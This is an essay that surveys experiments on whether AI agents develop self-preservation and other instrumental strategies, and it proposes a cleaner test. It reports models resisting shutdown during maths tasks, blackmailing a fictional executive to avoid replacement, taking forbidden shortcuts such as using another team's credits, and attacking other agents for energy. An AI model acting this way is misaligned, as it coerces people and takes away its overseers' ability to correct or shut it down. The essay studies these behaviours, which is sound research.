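Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues ran what is still one of the clearest tests of what agents do without human text. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), they trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby objects, but no text or human examples. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers were scored the opposite way. Neither team earned points for touching a box.

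After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in. After 10 million more, the hiders began dragging the ramps away and locking them down before building. Eventually the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box first. The researchers hadn't expected the box riding, which exploited a quirk of the simulation, so the agents can't have learned it from a person.

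The hiders began to lock the ramps only after the seekers had learned to use them. The researchers report three independent training runs, which makes this a small case of repeated invention, although all three used the same program and rules. All the agents within a run shared one network. With separate networks, the agents still went through all six stages, but more slowly.

However, all the hiders had the same objective. An appendix to the paper describes a variant in which hiders lost points only when seekers collected food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before they could move, then boxed them in. Whether the two objectives led to the same solution depends on how finely we describe the strategies. Both put a barrier between the seekers and their target, but the hiders built a shelter in the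 original game and confined the seekers in the variant.

In another variant, the hiders didn't pursue every useful strategy. They could earn extra points by eating food that kept reappearing at random places in the middle of the room. When the food area was small, they built a fort big enough to enclose it. When the area's sides were a quarter as long as the room's, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The larger fort would have earned them more, but either they never discovered how to build it or building it took too much effort.

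The hiders learned by trial and reward over millions of games, so their shelter-building is more like an evolved habit than a deliberate invention such as pottery. It still supports the claim that agents facing a problem can develop a strategy without human examples.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Most later experiments use language models, which have all learned from human text. Researchers can still test whether the models' behaviour depends on the problem they are given.

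Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

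Instructions made a large difference to how often the models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions put shutdown above every other instruction.

Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that nothing harmful was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came mostly from Grok 4.

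Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. In the team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs after being warned to allow the shutdown. It did so every time when the instructions also said that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, even when the team told it that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with these clearer instructions.

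The team's control experiment is more informative about the second prediction. It used the original instructions but asked the models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers. All three complied every time, in 1,000 runs for Gemini and 500 for each OpenAI model. A model with a drive to survive would have had as much reason to resist after the maths as before it, whereas one that resisted only to finish the task would have had no reason left.

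The DeepMind result is therefore evidence against a survival drive, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either. Palisade's researchers say they never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and that it comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

Gemini may instead have been trying to do what the user wanted and guessed wrong. In its written reasoning, it often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. Every model also had the same kind of maths task, so the tests can't show whether agents with different final goals would resist shutdown.

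### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested usefulness more directly. They gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a limited budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval. Each model attempted eight versions of every job, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers scored most runs by checking the final state of the system, so the results depended little on the models' explanations.

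The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. In the basic version, where the rules forbade it and the official procedure worked, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37.

In two other versions of the experiment, the rules allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the job in only one. The models took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped and in less than 1 per cent when it didn't. If they had a general tendency to acquire extra credits or running time, they should have taken the useless shortcut too. Calling the job critical left the rate unchanged, and adding existential stakes lowered it by half a percentage point. If the models had mainly been imitating stories about desperate machines, we might have expected this dramatic language to have a larger effect.

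Some evidence also suggests that models drop a shortcut when they have a better means. An audit confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts towards completing the job, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official procedure first. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. This fell to 4 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. But a reminder of the rules also reduced it to 4, so the reporting option may have worked partly by reminding the models that the shortcut was forbidden.

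The problem can't explain why the models differed so much. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. In one blocked job, GLM-5.1 covered a budget shortfall with another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished. As with Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, a means can be equally useful to two agents but acceptable to only one.

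The seven jobs also don't amount to seven final goals. Like Tarsney's flight booker and program repairer, the models may all have had the same final goal of doing what the user asked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that showing a shortcut is useful within a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

### Blackmail with nothing to protect

The best-known experiment on self-preservation is Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study of June 2025. A model with access to a fictional company's emails learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive stopped the shutdown. The researchers had removed less harmful options, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have chosen one if it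 had been available.

The researchers also varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the model faced replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that the models often acted to defend their original goal against both the company and a possible successor.

In the most revealing version, each model had no explicit goal and was told that its successor would share its priorities and perform better. This fits the exception Bostrom makes for an agent whose work someone else will carry on. If self-preservation were only a means to other goals, the models should have had little reason to resist replacement, yet most of them resorted to blackmail.

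The second prediction seems to fail here, though not completely. Some models expressed doubt that the successor really had the same priorities, which would be a good instrumental reason to resist. Others argued that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake. Others stated only that self-preservation was important, which sounds more like a disposition or a line from a story than instrumental reasoning.

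Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. The name doesn't change how useful sabotage is, so it shouldn't have mattered if the model had been responding only to the problem.

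The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered situations like these, so the model relied on what it had learned from text. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story typically would. They think science fiction was the most likely source of this behavior.

### Survival in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a grid where moving used energy and food restored it. They told each agent that it would die if it ran out of energy, and that it could share energy, reproduce or kill another agent for its energy, but they didn't give it a goal.

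In one test, two agents began side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. The published averages imply six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one.

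These agents had no task that survival could help with, so it is hard to call their survival a means to anything. Some of their behavior didn't help them survive either. In another test, copies of GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, though each reproduction used 150 units of energy. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival and that the models learned it from there. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the models' training text.

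In one experiment, the agents had a goal, which was to collect treasure to the north. GPT-4o always headed for the treasure when the path was safe, but did so in just 33 per cent of trials when the only way led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went every time. An agent that cared only about the treasure should cross the poison if it can collect the treasure before dying. But the instructions said only that it would "die soon", and the agents that entered the poison got about half as far as on the safe path, so they probably died on the way. If so, GPT-4o lost no treasure by refusing, and we can't tell from the result whether it valued its life or had noticed that the trip was pointless.

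Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human data, perhaps including people's concern for strangers. Saving another model could be instrumental if that model were helping with the work. Otherwise, instrumental self-preservation doesn't predict this behavior.

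### Changing what models read

To test whether models learn such behaviour from stories about AI, researchers can change the stories in the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third learned from ordinary text plus many invented documents about AIs behaving badly, and the fourth from ordinary text plus many about AIs behaving well. The invented documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text.

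The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would serve many goals.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
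| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had written the documents to match some of the scenarios, so the fall from 45 to 9 per cent might have happened because the model had already seen the answers. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is more convincing, because those scenarios had no matching documents. Stories about bad AIs had much less effect, and none on the unmatched scenarios.

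A model choosing at random between two actions would pick the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model's 45 per cent is close to that rate, and may reflect a small model's confusion more than a drive to survive. But random choice wouldn't explain why removing text about AI lowered the rate so much, so training text about AI clearly affects the choice. The filter left in what people have written about their own survival, however, so we can't attribute the remaining 31 per cent to independent invention.

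The effect also outlasted some further training. After the researchers had trained the models to act as assistants and instructed them to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps it is easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it can recognize.

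Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with the blackmail scenario. They trained a model further on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that lived up to it. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test situations and blackmail was still just as useful. But training on a constitution teaches a model values as well as expectations about how AIs behave, so the model may have stopped imitating bad AIs or come to care more about not harming people.

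Values seem to be at least part of the answer. Training on examples in which the model only declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about their own ethical dilemma worked at least as well, with far less text.

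The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic-misalignment test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so their scores partly reflect that training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did. Even so, developers can evidently stop models from behaving a certain way in a test, even though the behaviour would be as useful there as before.

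### Does training for success encourage self-preservation?

If agents learn that staying on helps them succeed, training that rewards success might make them more inclined to protect themselves. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) by following one model through its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues with 76 tasks on subjects such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour.

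The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. A judge model classed OLMo's answers as instrumental in 25.0 per cent of tasks after OLMo had learned from example answers, and in 38.2 per cent after it had learned which answers people prefer. The rate reached 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. The rate for a larger version also fell overall, from 35.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

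This is evidence against the idea that any training for success produces self-preservation, but it is a weak test of convergence. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, mainly in subjects such as maths and coding. Staying switched on presumably didn't help the model get those answers right, whereas the shelters in hide-and-seek improved the score.

The measurements are also uncertain. The benchmark scores only what a model writes, not what it does. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues put more trust in the direction of the change than in the exact rates.

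### Which explanation each experiment favours

The table lists the explanation that fits each experiment best, though in most cases the others remain possible.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek (Baker and colleagues) | The opponents' skills and, in variants, the objective | Separate discovery through training |
| Shutdown during maths (Palisade and Google DeepMind) | Clarity of the instructions, and whether the task was finished | Finishing the task, or misreading the user |
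| Computing jobs (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | Usefulness, permission and access to the official procedure | Usefulness for the task |
| Agentic misalignment (Anthropic) | Conflict of goals and threat of replacement | Copying or disposition, with some distrust of the successor |
| Name and stories (Kutasov and colleagues) | The AI's name and the training documents | Copying from human text, limited by learned values |
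| Foraging world (Masumori and Ikegami) | Scarcity, danger and the word "game" | Copying from human text |
| Stories about AI (Tice and colleagues) | What the training text says about AI | Copying from human text |
| Stages of training (Alparslan and colleagues) | Amount of reinforcement learning | None clearly |

The experiments with ordinary tasks mostly support the view that agents pursue instrumental goals because those goals are useful, while the experiments with dramatic threats mostly support the view that agents are copying. This may be because a model treats a budget shortfall as a problem to solve but responds to a villainous executive by playing a role.

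### The missing test

None of these experiments tests all four predictions. The hide-and-seek agents learned without human text, but the hiders mostly shared one objective. The experiment with computing jobs varied usefulness, but all ten models had learned from human text and may have shared the goal of pleasing the user. A decisive test would need unrelated agents with different final goals, no contact between them, and a shared obstacle that researchers could remove.

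Several teams would each train agents from scratch in the same simulated world, without using human text or sharing networks, training data or results. Since engineers read the same papers, the organizers would have to assign the teams different designs and learning methods, and tell them the rules of the world but not which strategy the organizers were looking for.

Each agent would have its own final goal, built into its reward. One might dig a canal, another sort stones by colour and a third keep a pond at a constant level. A few should have goals they can finish almost at once, and at least one should do best by standing idle. Including these agents would test whether a strategy appears even where it is useless.

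The obstacle could be a power cut that stops every agent at nightfall. An agent might store energy, work faster, build a helper that keeps working, or accept the delay. The researchers would decide in advance which actions count as the same strategy, so they couldn't choose a convenient level of description afterwards. They would then run the same world without power cuts. In further versions, stored energy would do nothing, or a ready-made helper would finish the work just as well.

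For an agent with goal g, the effect of the obstacle on a strategy such as storing energy is:

C(g) = P(strategy | g, obstacle) − P(strategy | g, no obstacle)

If 80 per cent of canal diggers store energy when there are power cuts and 10 per cent do so when there are none, C is 0.7. If the first figure is still 80 per cent but 75 per cent store energy without power cuts, C is only 0.05, and a disposition to hoard is the better explanation. If convergence is correct, C should be large for most of the long-term goals and close to zero for agents that finish before nightfall.

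Using separate teams avoids Galton's problem, which is that cases with a shared origin are not independent evidence. If five teams' agents each settled at random on one of four equally good strategies, all five would agree only 1 time in 256. Agents that started from the same trained network might agree because they all inherited a single choice from it.

Because an agent can keep a habit after it stops being useful, the researchers would also have to train some agents without power cuts and introduce the cuts later. An agent that handled its first power cut sensibly would be more like the volunteers who worked out how to flake stone than like the hiders, who needed millions of games.

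Researchers could run a version of the same test on language models trained on different texts. This would be expensive but possible, since each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. Filtering out stories about AI would be easier than removing everything people have written about staying alive. The second filter would leave very little text, because even cookbooks are written for people who want to eat.

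Agents trained without human text may also be too limited to discover anything as abstract as protecting their own operation, so a negative result would be hard to interpret. A positive result would show that unrelated agents with different goals can discover the same means, but not that a language model that resists shutdown came to do so in the same way.
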